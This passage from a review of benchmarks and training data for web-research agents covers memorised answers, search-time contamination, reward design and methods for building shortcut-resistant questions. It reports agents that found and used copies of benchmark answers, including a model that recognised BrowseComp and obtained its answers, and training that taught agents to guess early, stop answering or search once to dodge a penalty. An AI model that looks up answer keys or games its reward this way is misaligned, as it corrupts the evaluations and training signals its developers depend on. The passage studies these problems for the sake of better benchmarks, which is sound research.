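| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |

*LiveBrowseComp* attributes the drop to models no longer being able to answer from memory, since people found the two sets equally hard. But the drops in its table are only loosely related to how many BrowseComp questions each model could answer from memory, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. MiniMax M2.5 could answer nearly twice as many as GLM 5.1 but dropped slightly less, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro could answer about as many as GLM 5.1 but dropped 11 points less. The paper puts the drops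 at roughly 25 to 40 points, but they range from 14 to 36 across all 11 models in its results.

Recent facts may also be harder for an agent to find. Wang and colleagues note in *EvoBrowseComp* that the web holds far less information about recent events than about older ones, and LiveBrowseComp also selects obscure events. When only two or three pages mention a fact, an agent depends on the search engine having indexed one of them. The human results partly answer this objection, since people had to find the same facts on the web. But the agents all used the same search service and page-reading tool, while people can work around a bad search engine by browsing a site directly. Chen and colleagues found that a better search engine raised GPT-5's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 55.9% to 70.1%, so search quality matters for stronger models than GPT-4.1 too. Putting LiveBrowseComp's supporting pages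 into a fixed document collection would show how much of the drop comes from indexing.

The paper also argues that BrowseComp rankings no longer predict how well a model searches. BrowseComp scores have a rank correlation of 0.87 with BrowseComp-ZH scores and 0.74 with LiveBrowseComp scores. With only 11 models, this difference means little, because a rough 95% confidence interval around 0.74 runs from about 0.25 to 0.93. Much of the difference also comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which ranked last on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Recalculating from the paper's published scores gives a correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp of 0.77 with this model and 0.92 without it. The four commercial models took the top four places on LiveBrowseComp and four of the top five on BrowseComp.

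Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, shows the same gap between searching and remembering on recent facts. In the *EvoBrowseComp* tests, it answered 46.2% of the English questions with tools and 9.0% without. On BrowseComp itself, Kimi K3 scores about 29 points higher in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) than Kimi-K2.6 does in the table above. Some of that increase may come from different software around the model. Without a closed-book score for Kimi K3, nobody can tell how much of the rest comes from better searching and how much from wider knowledge.

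### Finding the benchmark's answers online

An agent can also get an answer it doesn't know by finding a copy of the benchmark. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the dataset from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. In one run, the agent discarded its own calculation and gave the answer listed there. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%, which changes the overall score by less than one point.

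Blocking one site doesn't remove copies on other sites. Han and colleagues also restricted searches to pages from before the benchmark's release, which lowered scores further. This is only a rough check, because El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* that date filters are too unreliable for credible tests of this kind. They recommend using frozen copies of the web instead.

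Leaks are far more common for old examination questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found nearly a quarter of the questions together with their answers. Its current answer was right 19% of the time just before it found such a match and 79% one turn later.

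The paper's estimate that leaks raise scores by up to 4% is weakly supported. It matches the gap between the agent's score on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 24.8%, and its score on the 77 of them for which the search results contained no sign of a benchmark, 20.8%. But those 77 questions may simply be harder than the rest. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, which could raise its score by two points at most. A leak may also make no difference because the model already knows the answer. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 medical licensing questions from MedQA, but it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it.

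BrowseComp has the same problem. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its models had recognised the benchmark during testing and obtained the benchmark's answers. The published scores changed little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lowers the model's multi-agent score from 86.81% to 86.57%, after an improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions. With the leaked pages blocked, the model still solved eight of the 11 problems. Anthropic also corrected Claude Sonnet 4.6's multi-agent score from 82.62% to 82.07%, and that model still solved five of its 11 flagged problems.

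These corrections are tiny compared with the closed-book scores, although they include only the cases that the check caught. Benchmark developers can't rule out such leaks in advance, because whether an agent finds the answers depends on the model, its tools and the state of the web at the time. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend that testers review the log of each run and report any leaks alongside the score.

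### Training questions expire

The closed-book results matter for training as well as testing. A developer may write a question around a fact that current models don't know, but the next model learns from newer web pages and may know it, and so have much less reason to search. To deal with this, Wang and colleagues plan to test the questions in *EvoBrowseComp* every year and remove those that most of the newest models can answer without tools.

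A training set needs the same check whenever a developer switches to a new model. The check takes only a few attempts per question and no searches. The prompt should encourage guessing, as LiveBrowseComp's did, because a model may otherwise withhold an answer that it would still use to guide a search. Even then, the check misses questions for which the model remembers an intermediate fact but not the answer.

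Developers who use supervised fine-tuning should test the teacher model too, since it may have memorized answers that the student hasn't. In its trajectories, the teacher may then name an answer early and search only to confirm it, as in the earlier Cleopatra example. A student trained to imitate those trajectories would practise guessing without the knowledge that made the teacher's guesses right.

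## What agents learn when only the final answer is rewarded

Rewarding only the final answer can make a model more likely to take shortcuts, such as guessing early, on later questions. The model attempts each question several times. Because it chooses its words partly at random, it may guess early in some attempts and search at length in others. If an early guess is right, the update raises the probability of every step in that attempt, including the guess. The model then guesses more often on the next batch of questions, which produces more lucky guesses to reinforce.

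Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* that a widely used 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacked supporting documents for 3,321 of 9,000 multi-hop training questions. An agent that searched this copy and was trained with Search-R1's outcome reward still answered 1,697 of the 3,321 correctly at least once. It got 831 of these right on every attempt and learned nothing from them. Attempts at a question have zero weight in training when they all succeed or all fail. On the other 866, about a tenth of the training set, the agent was rewarded for answers it had probably recalled or guessed, though some may have come from other pages that state the same fact.

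When Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and retrained, average accuracy rose by 2 to 6 points. Part of this gain probably came from having more questions from which the agent could learn to search, not just from rewarding fewer guesses. With the 3,321 questions removed from training, Search-R1 averaged about 46% with either document collection, compared with 49.5% in the study's main comparison, which used all 9,000 questions.

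Supervised fine-tuning has a similar problem, because a developer who keeps every trajectory with a right answer also keeps the lucky guesses, and the student learns to imitate them. *VSearcher* (2026) selected 1,301 trajectories from Gemini 3 Pro by whether the final answer was correct. *Iris* (2026) describes a stricter filter, which also removes trivial trajectories and excludes poor steps, such as redundant searches, from the text that the student imitates. *SlimSearcher* (2026) ranks the correct trajectories for each question by their tool calls and length, and keeps the most efficient. This saves compute, but if a question has a shortcut, the most efficient correct trajectory probably took it.

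### A worked example

Suppose a model can answer a set of training questions in two ways. Searching once and then guessing gives the right answer 60% of the time, while using ten searches to check every clue gives it 70% of the time. At first, the model uses each method in half of its attempts.

The average reward is 0.65 and the standard deviation about 0.48. In a large group of attempts, a right answer therefore gets a weight of +0.73 and a wrong one −1.36, whichever route the model took. The one-search route averages −0.10 and the ten-search route +0.10. Training slowly shifts the model towards the longer route, so an outcome reward doesn't always favour shortcuts. But the signal is weak enough that in a group of eight attempts, four by each route, the short route produces more right answers than the long one about a quarter of the time.

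A cost on length or a limit on context can reverse the preference:

| Rule | Average reward, one search | Average reward, ten searches |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers earn 1, wrong answers 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The same, minus 0.02 per search | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| The same as the first, but 20% of ten-search attempts exceed the context limit and score 0 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

A deduction of just over 0.011 per search is enough, and so is a limit that cuts off slightly more than one in seven of the long attempts.

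The filter matters in the same way in fine-tuning. If a developer makes 100 attempts by each route and keeps those with right answers, 60 short trajectories and 70 long ones remain, so 46% of the training examples take the shortcut. If the developer instead makes one attempt by each route on every question and keeps the correct one, or the shorter one when both are correct, the share rises to 68%, assuming the two attempts succeed independently.

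The 60% success rate of guessing depends on the training questions. If guessing works only 5% of the time on later questions, the agent needs the longer route, which training has made it less likely to take.

### A planted cue

*Spurious Tool Use*, the earlier experiment with irrelevant tags, shows how an outcome reward can teach an agent to choose a tool based on the wrong feature of a question. The training set had 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, which suit a Python interpreter. In each training run, the experimenters added one tag to every question of one kind.

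An instruction to put the answer between two markers, which is unrelated to searching, raised the search rate on the harder of the two maths tests by 21.7 points. The tag that resembled a web index number had its largest effect on the simpler test, where accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without. A reward based only on the final answer can hardly correct a habit that lowers accuracy so little.

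The tag also had to match the tool. Code-like tags planted in the factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent was learning to search on those questions. The effect also depended on how consistently the tag appeared with factual questions. When 80% of the training examples with the answer-marker instruction were factual questions, the instruction raised searching on the harder maths test by 11.7 points, but at 70% it had no effect. A shortcut that works on only some training questions may therefore not become a habit. But these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, trained for 30 steps with a single run per condition, so the threshold may be quite different for a research agent.

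The experimenters also tested a remedy. A second model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the agent's reward by 0.5. This cut the tags' effect on searching to 0.3 points or less on both maths tests, without a clear loss of accuracy. It would be risky for research agents, because the judge was instructed to count double-checking as unnecessary, so an agent that remembered an answer would lose reward for verifying it.

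### Exact match and partial credit

The rule for comparing answers can also teach unwanted behaviour. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, retrained Search-R1 with different rewards. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven datasets was 39.1% when the reward was F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and 42.2% when it was exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. The agent trained on F1 even had the lower F1 score, 47.1 against 49.6.

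The training score fell sharply when the agent stopped giving answers, but its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed about the same. Xu and colleagues explain that a missing answer and a wrong answer both score zero, so the agent loses nothing by not answering. They subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the agent did not search and another 0.1 if it did not answer. Training became stable, accuracy rose to 42.9%, and F1 rose to 52.5.

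Their explanation is incomplete, because exact match also gives zero in both cases, yet training with it didn't collapse. The comparison also has no run that adds the two penalties to exact match, so the repaired reward's small advantage in accuracy may come from the penalties rather than from partial credit.

An agent can avoid a penalty for not searching by searching once, and it may learn to stop there. In the same study, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with exact match settled on exactly one search per question, on both single-fact and multi-hop datasets. Xu and colleagues saw this with all three reinforcement learning algorithms they tried, and attribute it to the small model's limited abilities. The 7-billion-parameter model made about two searches on both kinds of question under one algorithm, but adjusted the number under the other two.

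### Rewarding evidence as well as answers

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv et al., 2026) keeps the outcome reward but adds a score for how much of the question the agent has documented. One of its training questions starts from a charity that raises money for three health organisations. It leads through a hospital, a city known for its stone buildings, the city's bus station and a highway to a scenic road, and asks who took over the road in the early 1970s. An agent trained only on outcomes considered Ottawa and St. Paul, stopped trying to identify the city, and correctly answered the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, citing only pages about the highway and the road. An agent trained with the added score also identified the charity, the hospital and the city, which was Kingston, Ontario.

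To compute the score, a model first splits the question into single-fact statements, with placeholders for the names that the agent has to find. These statements serve as the rubric. After the agent answers, a judge model checks whether its final response names everything in each statement, and whether the text retrieved from the cited pages supports the statement with those names filled in. A supported statement counts only if it connects to the answer, either directly or through other supported statements that share a name. The rubric score $R_r$ is the share of statements that pass. The total reward is

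$$R = R_o\,(1-\alpha+\alpha\,\hat{R}_r)$$

where $R_o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\hat{R}_r$ is the rubric score divided by the highest rubric score in the group of attempts, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. A wrong answer still earns nothing, and a right one earns between 0.7 and 1.

In the worked example, suppose a correct guess has a third as many documented statements as the best attempt and so earns 0.8. With the context limit, the one-search route now averages 0.48. The ten-search route still averages 0.56, provided its right answers are fully documented, so it again earns the higher average reward.

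But the effect depends on the other attempts in the group. If many attempts fail, a lucky guess still scores above average, so training reinforces it, though less than a well-documented answer. If every attempt is right, the outcome reward alone provides no training signal, but the rubric puts the guesses below average. If all attempts use the same shortcut and are equally well documented, dividing by the highest score removes the rubric's effect.

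Zhang and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 questions. Attempts longer than 64,000 tokens scored zero. The table gives accuracy on BrowseComp with limits of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

| Training | 4B, 64k | 4B, 128k | 30B, 64k | 30B, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 7.7 | 14.1 | 12.2 | 20.5 |
| Then outcome reward | 12.9 | 14.7 | 16.0 | 18.9 |
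| Then outcome and rubric | 13.9 | 17.5 | 17.9 | 24.8 |

Training with the outcome reward improved the larger model's performance at the limit used in training but worsened it at a longer limit. Changes in the number of tool calls may explain this. The number fell early in training under both rewards, as the agents learned to stay within the limit. It then rose steadily under the rubric reward, but under the outcome reward it rose only slightly before falling again. Averaged over four short-answer benchmarks, the rubric reward beat the outcome reward by 2.6 points for the larger model at the training limit and by 6.0 points at the longer limit. For the smaller model, the differences were 5.1 and 8.0 points.

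Zhang and colleagues also compared the larger model's responses on BrowseComp questions that all its versions could solve. Before reinforcement learning, the model documented 4.5 of about ten statements per question. That number fell to 4.0 in the version trained only on outcomes and rose to 5.2 in the version trained with the rubric. These counts cover only what the final response cites, so an agent may have checked a clue without mentioning it.

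The ablations, which remove or change one part at a time, used the smaller model. Without the requirement that statements connect to the answer, its BrowseComp score at the longer limit fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. Agents had learned to find names that fitted single statements but were unrelated to the answer. Giving the rubric score to wrong answers as well lowered accuracy to 13.3%, which was lower than with the outcome reward alone. When few attempts in a group are right, a wrong but well-cited attempt can score above the group average, and training then reinforces it. Removing the separate check for names changed the score by only one point, which could be chance. Scores also varied unevenly with $\alpha$ (14.7% at 0, 13.0% at 0.1, 17.5% at 0.3 and 17.0% at 0.5), so small differences between these runs are weak evidence.

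The method depends on the accuracy of the judge model. In a check of ten trajectories, the model's decisions matched human decisions for 97.7% of names and 95.1% of statements. The method also needs questions with explicit requirements, which open-ended tasks often lack.

### Repairing the reward or the question

Other developers reward searching directly. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes a capped bonus for search effort that applies only if the answer earns some credit, because an unconditional bonus could encourage pointless calls. Even with these conditions, an agent could find the answer at once and then make redundant searches to collect the bonus.

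Zhao and colleagues compared the plain outcome reward with three methods that give credit to individual steps. The outcome reward had the highest average accuracy in three of five settings. One of the other methods rewards each step for raising the probability the model assigns to the right answer. It led to nearly twice as many searches as another method in one setting, but the agent had already seen about 40% of the documents its queries returned. Training with the outcome reward didn't improve queries either. The trained agent's queries found 37% of the supporting documents, while the untrained model's, given the same search history, found 42%. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, did improve overall performance by adding rewards for retrieval steps, though the effect depended on which signal they used and which steps got the credit.

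Any reward can only select among things the model already does. An agent that finds the answer with one query and then documents every clue gets the full rubric score, but it has practised checking much more than finding. A question with no shortcut makes the agent practise finding under any reward, and it also improves fine-tuning data. But it can't make an agent check the remaining clues once it has a convincing candidate. Zhang and colleagues' agent trained only on outcomes learned to skip clues, even though its training questions came from DeepDive, a dataset that is far from the worst for shortcuts. When Deng and colleagues ran one model on seven datasets, the average answer hit time for DeepDive was 15.5 rounds, later than for four of the others.

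With an evidence rubric, a developer pays for a judge model to grade every attempt, while a question only needs to be repaired once, at least until newer models know its answer. Developers can combine the two, since the rubric teaches the agent to check its answer and repairing the question makes the answer harder to find.

### How little is known about lasting habits

There is very little direct evidence that shortcut-prone research questions cause lasting habits. The *PhantomEnvironments* experiment comes closest, but its training took place in fictional worlds.

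Deng and colleagues say only that shortcuts "may limit the training signal". They found that training on questions built with fewer safeguards lowers BrowseComp scores, but they did not measure the trained agents' search habits. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025) does report search counts. On BrowseComp-Plus, an agent trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA made 1.39 searches per question and answered 3.0% correctly, while one trained on the paper's own synthetic questions made 8.24 and answered 16.5% correctly. Training questions evidently affect how much an agent searches. But most questions in Natural Questions need only one search, so an agent could learn from them to stop early without ever taking a shortcut.

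Zhang and colleagues changed the reward but not the questions, so we can't tell from their results how much of the harm came from the questions. None of these experiments tested whether further training on better questions would remove a habit, so nobody yet knows how persistent such habits are.

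## Choosing the entities and facts behind a question

Developers have to start preventing shortcuts when they choose the entities and facts for a question, before they write it. Several methods from 2025 and early 2026 focus on making the evidence graph deeper, more branched or more tangled. This creates a long route to the answer without removing the shorter ones.

### Adding structure

InfoSeek, the method in *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research*, builds a tree of facts from one seed page. It extends the tree by following a relation from one entity to another, and it hides an entity by replacing its name with several claims about it. In the paper's example, the answer is a mathematician who was born in London, studied at Cambridge and earned a PhD at Princeton in 1938. InfoSeek then replaces London with a European city whose official language is English and whose population exceeds five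 million, so the solver has to identify the city too. The method produced 52,138 questions for $571.80, about a cent each.

No claim about an entity may have a set of matching candidates that contains another claim's set. In principle, this excludes any claim that identifies the entity alone, because a set with only that entity in it would be inside every other claim's set. But two claims together may still identify the entity. A solver could probably skip the puzzle about the city, since few mathematicians studied at Cambridge and received a Princeton doctorate in 1938. The claims about an entity also come from its own page, so a single page can confirm all of them. The filters in the paper's algorithm wouldn't remove questions with either problem, because they discard a question only if a model answers it with no documents, or if a model can't answer it when given the supporting documents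 mixed with irrelevant ones.

The paper also reports that Qwen2.5-72B failed on 88.1% of the questions with three nodes and 94.1% of those with seven or more. It presents this as evidence that extra nodes add difficulty, but the model had no search tool, so the test measured memory. The paper is also inconsistent about shortcuts in the training trajectories. According to the main text, a second model filtered them out, but according to the appendix, the developers deliberately kept them to give a small model varied strategies to learn from.

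Tao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *WebShaper*, fix the logical form of a question before they collect facts for it. Their basic unit is the set of things that stand in some relation $R$ to a member of another set $V$:

$$R(V) = \{u : (u,v)\in R \ \text{or}\ (v,u)\in R \ \text{for some } v\in V\}$$

If $R$ is "born in" and $V$ contains only 1990, then $R(V)$ is everyone born in 1990. A union loosens a condition, an intersection adds one, and putting another such set in place of $V$ adds a step. Players who were active in 2004 or 2005 and belonged to an East German football team founded in 1966 form the set

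$$T = R_{\text{team}}(T_1)\cap\big(R_{\text{active}}(\{2004\})\cup R_{\text{active}}(\{2005\})\big)$$

$$T_1 = R_{\text{founded}}(\{1966\})\cap R_{\text{type}}(\{\text{East German football team}\})$$

To find the players, a solver must first work out that $T_1$ is Berliner FC Dynamo.

WebShaper starts from 18,000 simpler questions that a model wrote from linked Wikipedia pages. An agent replaces each named entity at the outer edge of a question with a description built from new web facts, which leaves the answer unchanged. This keeps names far from the answer, so a solver can't use them to skip the steps in between. It also avoids padding, such as the fact that Dynamo Berlin is based in Berlin, which links one name to another without adding a step.

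The question's logical structure is exact, but the facts used to fill it may not be. When the agent replaces a name with a description, the validation step checks only that the name is the right type of thing and that a model can't guess it directly. The description may therefore fit several things, or one clue may be specific enough to identify the right one by itself. One finished question asks for the title of a section whose author also wrote a scholarly article on contact between the medieval Norse and Native North Americans, which appeared in an archaeology journal that also published an article on Lake Mohave artefacts. The question doesn't name the author, but a search for the article on Norse contact would probably find them without the clue about the journal.

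*DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) builds questions from random walks through two public knowledge graphs, which are databases of entities and their relations. Each walk has five to nine steps and visits only entities with four to eight outgoing links, because entities with more links tend to be well known and those with fewer make the path hard to extend. A language model picks the most relevant next entity at each step, and another turns the path into a vaguely worded question about an attribute of the last entity. Lu and colleagues keep only the 3,250 questions that GPT-4o with basic search failed four times.

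A question built from a long walk also describes entities near the end of the path, and if those descriptions are specific enough, the agent can start there instead of at the beginning. One agent answered DeepDive's question about the St. Lawrence Parks Commission this way, without identifying the charity, the hospital or the city.

The method in *REDSearcher* (2026) controls two properties of the evidence graph. One is treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. It is calculated by covering the graph with overlapping groups of nodes and arranging the groups in a tree, so that every linked pair shares a group and the groups containing any one node are connected in the tree. The treewidth $k$ is one less than the smallest possible size of the largest group. A chain has treewidth 1, a loop has 2, and four entities all linked to each other have 3. If a solver considers $d$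 candidates at each of $N$ steps, *REDSearcher* estimates the work as roughly $N\,d^{\,k+1}$. With ten candidates per step, turning a chain into a loop multiplies the work by ten.

This estimate applies to a solver that has to try combinations. The paper illustrates a loop with a question about a 1990 gangster film whose director cast his own daughter as the main character's daughter. Its example of the four-way structure is a question about a technology co-founder who lost a power struggle in the mid-1980s and whose first company later bought his next company's core technology. Many people would immediately answer *The Godfather Part III* and Steve Jobs without trying any combinations.

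The other property is source dispersion, the smallest number of documents that together contain the information for the whole graph. It resembles $M(P)$ in the theory of search cost, but $M(P)$ covers only a subset of clues that identifies the answer. A graph may need ten documents even though two of its clues, found on the same page, are enough to identify the answer.

REDSearcher starts from Wikipedia entities whose pages are neither very short nor very long. It collects relations from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, follows hyperlinks to other pages, and has an agent add links that create loops. It also rewrites some facts so that the solver needs another tool, for example by describing a city as about two hours' drive west of another place.

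One of REDSearcher's checks may let shortcuts in. It enters each question in full into a search engine and keeps only those whose answer appears in the excerpts from the top 50 results. This removes answers that the web barely supports, but it also favours questions that an agent can solve by pasting them into a search box. LiveBrowseComp's question writers had to meet the opposite condition. The problem seems limited, perhaps because agents usually see far fewer than 50 results. In Deng and colleagues' comparison of seven datasets, answers to REDSearcher questions first appeared after 18.7 rounds on average, later than in any other dataset except FORT.

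### Obscure entities and closed loops

FORT begins by choosing a root entity that models are unlikely to have learned much about in training. Deng and colleagues draw it from broad Wikidata categories, leave out abstract concepts, and prefer obscure entities, especially those without an English Wikipedia page. They then use a quick search to remove entities with too little evidence on the web. A missing English page is only a rough sign of obscurity, since a model trained on a lot of Chinese text may have learned many facts about a Chinese television actor.

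To measure the effect of this preference, they removed it, left the rest of the method unchanged and tested 3,000 questions. The solver's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 72.0%, and its average number of retrieval calls fell from 92.3 to 76.4. The answer-before-evidence rate rose only from 12.7% to 15.3%. Obscure entities apparently did more to lengthen the search than to stop the model from naming the answer early.

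The next step is to look for a cycle in Wikidata that contains the root entity. For example, a violinist may have studied with a teacher who conducted an orchestra that later recorded with the violinist. A question built on a cycle can describe each entity through its neighbours and name none of them, whereas a chain of clues usually starts from a name. FORT prepares a library of small cycles in advance, removing duplicates and any cycles that run through hubs (entities linked to very many others). If no cycle contains the root, the graph starts from the root alone.

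FORT then repeats four steps:

1. Take the unprocessed entity farthest from the root, provided it is fewer than four links away.
2. Collect facts about it from several sources and combine some of them into new facts.
3. Discard facts that conflict with other evidence or concern a different entity.
4. Select facts that reveal little individually, and add the new entities they mention.

It stops after adding 20 entities or when it has none left to expand. It expands the farthest entity first, so it follows one line of facts to the limit before returning to the others. It adds only links that lead to new entities, so the new branches form trees and any loops come from the starting cycle.

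### Weak facts that identify together

FORT takes facts from Wikidata, web pages, structured databases, Google Scholar and Google Maps. It avoids selecting several facts from the same page or record and, where it can, spreads the facts about the root entity across different kinds of source, so one page is less likely to support several clues. For other entities, it samples only some of the sources because it usually keeps only one or two facts about each entity.

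It also derives facts that probably appear on no single page. Deng and colleagues use four methods:

| Method | What FORT finds | Derived fact |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence bridging | Separate records of concerts by two artists at one venue | The two artists performed at the same venue |
| Count aggregation | A film's cast list and the awards each actor has won | The film features at least two winners of a certain award |
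| Numerical relation | The birth years of a researcher and the researcher's advisor | The advisor is a certain number of years older |
| Meta-fact extraction | The full lyrics of a song | A certain word appears at least three times |

An agent can't find a derived fact by searching for its wording. It has to find the separate records and compare them itself, or open the song and count. When Deng and colleagues removed only the derived facts, the number of calls needed to solve a question fell from 92.3 to 78.6, but accuracy rose by just three points and the answer appeared only about two rounds earlier. The agent may therefore have done much of the extra searching to check clues after the answer had appeared.

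A search for an obscure entity may return a better-known namesake, so it is easy to attach facts to the wrong entity. FORT checks for this and similar errors. A page may be about a company with a similar name, or use the same abbreviation for something else, as when IIS means Microsoft's web server instead of a research institute. It may describe the previous director of an office, or a bureau of the same name in another region. It may also cover a whole television series when the fact should concern only the third season. FORT also rejects a fact that contradicts its own source, other retrieved evidence or facts already in the graph.

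From the facts that pass, a language model selects those that are weak alone but useful in combination. For Marie Curie, it would choose the fact that she worked at a university in France over the fact that she won Nobel Prizes in two scientific fields, because the second is true only of her.

Several weak facts can together be enough to identify one entity. Suppose there are 100,000 candidates and each fact is true of one in ten, independently of the others. One fact leaves 10,000 candidates, four leave about ten, and five leave about one, so the solver needs all five. Real facts are seldom independent, though. Most people who worked at a French university also lived in France, so adding a clue about living there would exclude almost nobody. Other combinations may exclude far more candidates than the model choosing the facts predicts, because it rates each fact by how distinctive it seems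 and doesn't count candidates.

### Counting candidates inside Wikipedia

In a closed collection, a developer can count the candidates. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoHoSearch*, do this for a benchmark, using a graph of 7.62 million Wikipedia entities joined by 265 million hyperlinks. For a link from entity $A$ to entity $B$, they count all entities of the same type as $A$ that also link to $B$:

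$$S(A\to B)=\{e : \mathrm{type}(e)=\mathrm{type}(A),\ e \text{ links to } B\}$$

The simpler of their two designs links the answer to three other entities. Each link must fit more than three candidates, any two links together must fit more than one, and all three must fit only the answer, so no link can be left out. The question describes each of the three entities through one or two further links instead of naming it, and these must also leave more than one candidate. The other design joins up to ten entities in a graph with loops, and a program searches all of Wikipedia for another set of entities that fits the same pattern.

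This is a much firmer guarantee than a language model's judgement, but it applies to hyperlinks, not to the clues in the finished question. An album may link to a musician who wrote, produced or sang on it. If the question specifies that the musician wrote a track, fewer albums fit, and two clues may be enough to identify the answer. Zhao and colleagues try to catch this by testing the descriptions, alone and together, against a search engine and a language model. A link can also pass with only four candidates, which an agent could check quickly. Because the wording for all three links comes from the answer's own Wikipedia page, an agent that finds the page can use it to confirm them all.

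Even so, the questions are hard. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 models tested, at 34.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made a median of 59 tool calls on the questions it answered correctly, compared with 26 on BrowseComp. The questions are hard partly because the developers dropped those that an earlier DeepSeek model could answer repeatedly.

EvoBrowseComp relies on new information instead. Wang and colleagues gathered about 50,000 seed entities from recent news and official websites. One agent collects facts and drafts a question. A second agent filters the facts, using the web to cross-check any dated after 1 January 2026 and rejecting older ones that it judges too popular. The answer must depend on a new fact, but other clues may be older, because new facts alone were too scarce for complex questions.

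A third agent turns the draft into a graph. Software checks the graph for disconnected parts, which are redundant, and for paths that bypass the intended steps to the answer. The agents revise the question at least five times and continue until the software finds neither. But the software can find only bypasses that appear in the graph, which doesn't show which facts share a web page or how many people fit a clue.

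*SearchArt* (2026), from a team at Huawei Cloud, describes a method for making training questions from entities that have few links themselves but lead to well-connected neighbourhoods. It finds these entities by taking random walks from each candidate and examining where they lead. An agent then expands the graph with information from the web, searching specifically for missing steps and poorly connected entities. The method samples many smaller graphs from the expanded one and ranks them by depth, width, number of links and how dispersed their evidence is.

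When collecting facts, SearchArt favours uncommon ones over descriptions that many pages repeat, while FORT does nearly the reverse. A model is less likely to remember an uncommon fact, but such a fact is also more likely to fit only one entity, so it can make a clue too specific unless the wording later makes it vaguer.

### The cost of obscurity

Obscure entities also make it harder to spread the evidence across pages. Everything the web records about a minor composer may be on one biographical page, which would then support every clue. Drawing facts from several kinds of source helps only if those sources exist. Derived facts help more, because they also draw on records about other people or places.

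Thin coverage also makes errors harder to detect. Wang and colleagues had people check 400 of their questions and found that 94.2% had entirely correct evidence, and 87.8% also had clear wording that matched the evidence and an answer that followed from it. In *REDSearcher*, just over 85% of 500 questions passed a check of their logic and sources. Deng and colleagues examined 50 FORT questions that had needed no repair and found that 96% had correct answers and 94% had only one correct answer. The three checks used different standards, so their results can't be used to rank the methods.

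Confirming that an answer is unique is especially hard. For 29.2% of the LoHoSearch questions, the annotators found no other answer after a thorough search but couldn't rule one out. The large number of candidates makes such a question as hard for a person to check as for an agent to answer.

If no attempt matches a wrong reference answer, every attempt fails and the question has no effect on training. A wrong reference does harm when a careless attempt happens to match it. Questions with several valid answers also do harm if only one earns the reward. In both cases, the agent's reward depends partly on chance.

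The finished questions also differ from those people usually ask. Someone asking about a composer will normally give the composer's name, but these methods hide the name and make finding it the task. *SearchArt* has a separate process for producing questions that reflect what users want to know and the decisions they face. Lu and colleagues trained their agent mainly on difficult questions and report that, as a side effect, it searches more than it needs to.

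## Wording, testing and repairing the question

An evidence graph with a long route to the answer can still produce an easy question if the wording states exactly what the agent was supposed to find. The question about Jack Munro, for example, repeated his public statement almost word for word. Developers respond by making the wording vaguer and by having an agent attempt each draft to see whether a shortcut remains. But vaguer wording lets more answers fit, so it may make the question unfair as well as harder.

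### Making the clues vaguer

*WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) describes an early method that relies heavily on vague wording. The method takes a random walk through the web from a rare entity, selects part of the resulting graph and obscures the details when it writes the question. An exact date becomes "in the early 2010s", a founder's name becomes the initial F, and a market share becomes "less than 1%". OpenAI's o4-mini, with browsing tools, answered 47.3% of these questions, compared with 90.2% of those in WebDancer, an earlier training set.

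Not all of this difference comes from harder searching. After inspecting questions by hand, Li and colleagues concluded that some may have no unique answer, because several things can satisfy all the vague clues. They say the intended answer always satisfies the clues, which would rule out a plainly wrong answer key but not a second right answer. One of their two printed examples casts doubt on this claim. It asks for a musical piece associated with a South American capital, with a melody by a musician who trained in western Colombia, but the listed answer is "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris.

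In FORT, the writing model chooses an answer and a part of the graph, removes redundant facts, and replaces the names of intermediate entities with phrases such as "the artist" or "the institution". It fuzzes the remaining names and values, which means replacing them with true but vaguer descriptions. Deng and colleagues list five kinds of fuzzing.

| Kind of fuzzing | Exact value | Replacement |
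|---|---|---|
| Category generalisation | International Monetary Fund | An international financial institution |
| Range relaxation | 1863 | The second half of the nineteenth century |
| Meta-attribute description | Hannah | A person whose given name is a palindrome |
| Arithmetic encoding | 17,921 | A five-digit prime number whose digits sum to 20 |
| Contrastive exclusion | Canada | A country in North America that does not border Mexico |

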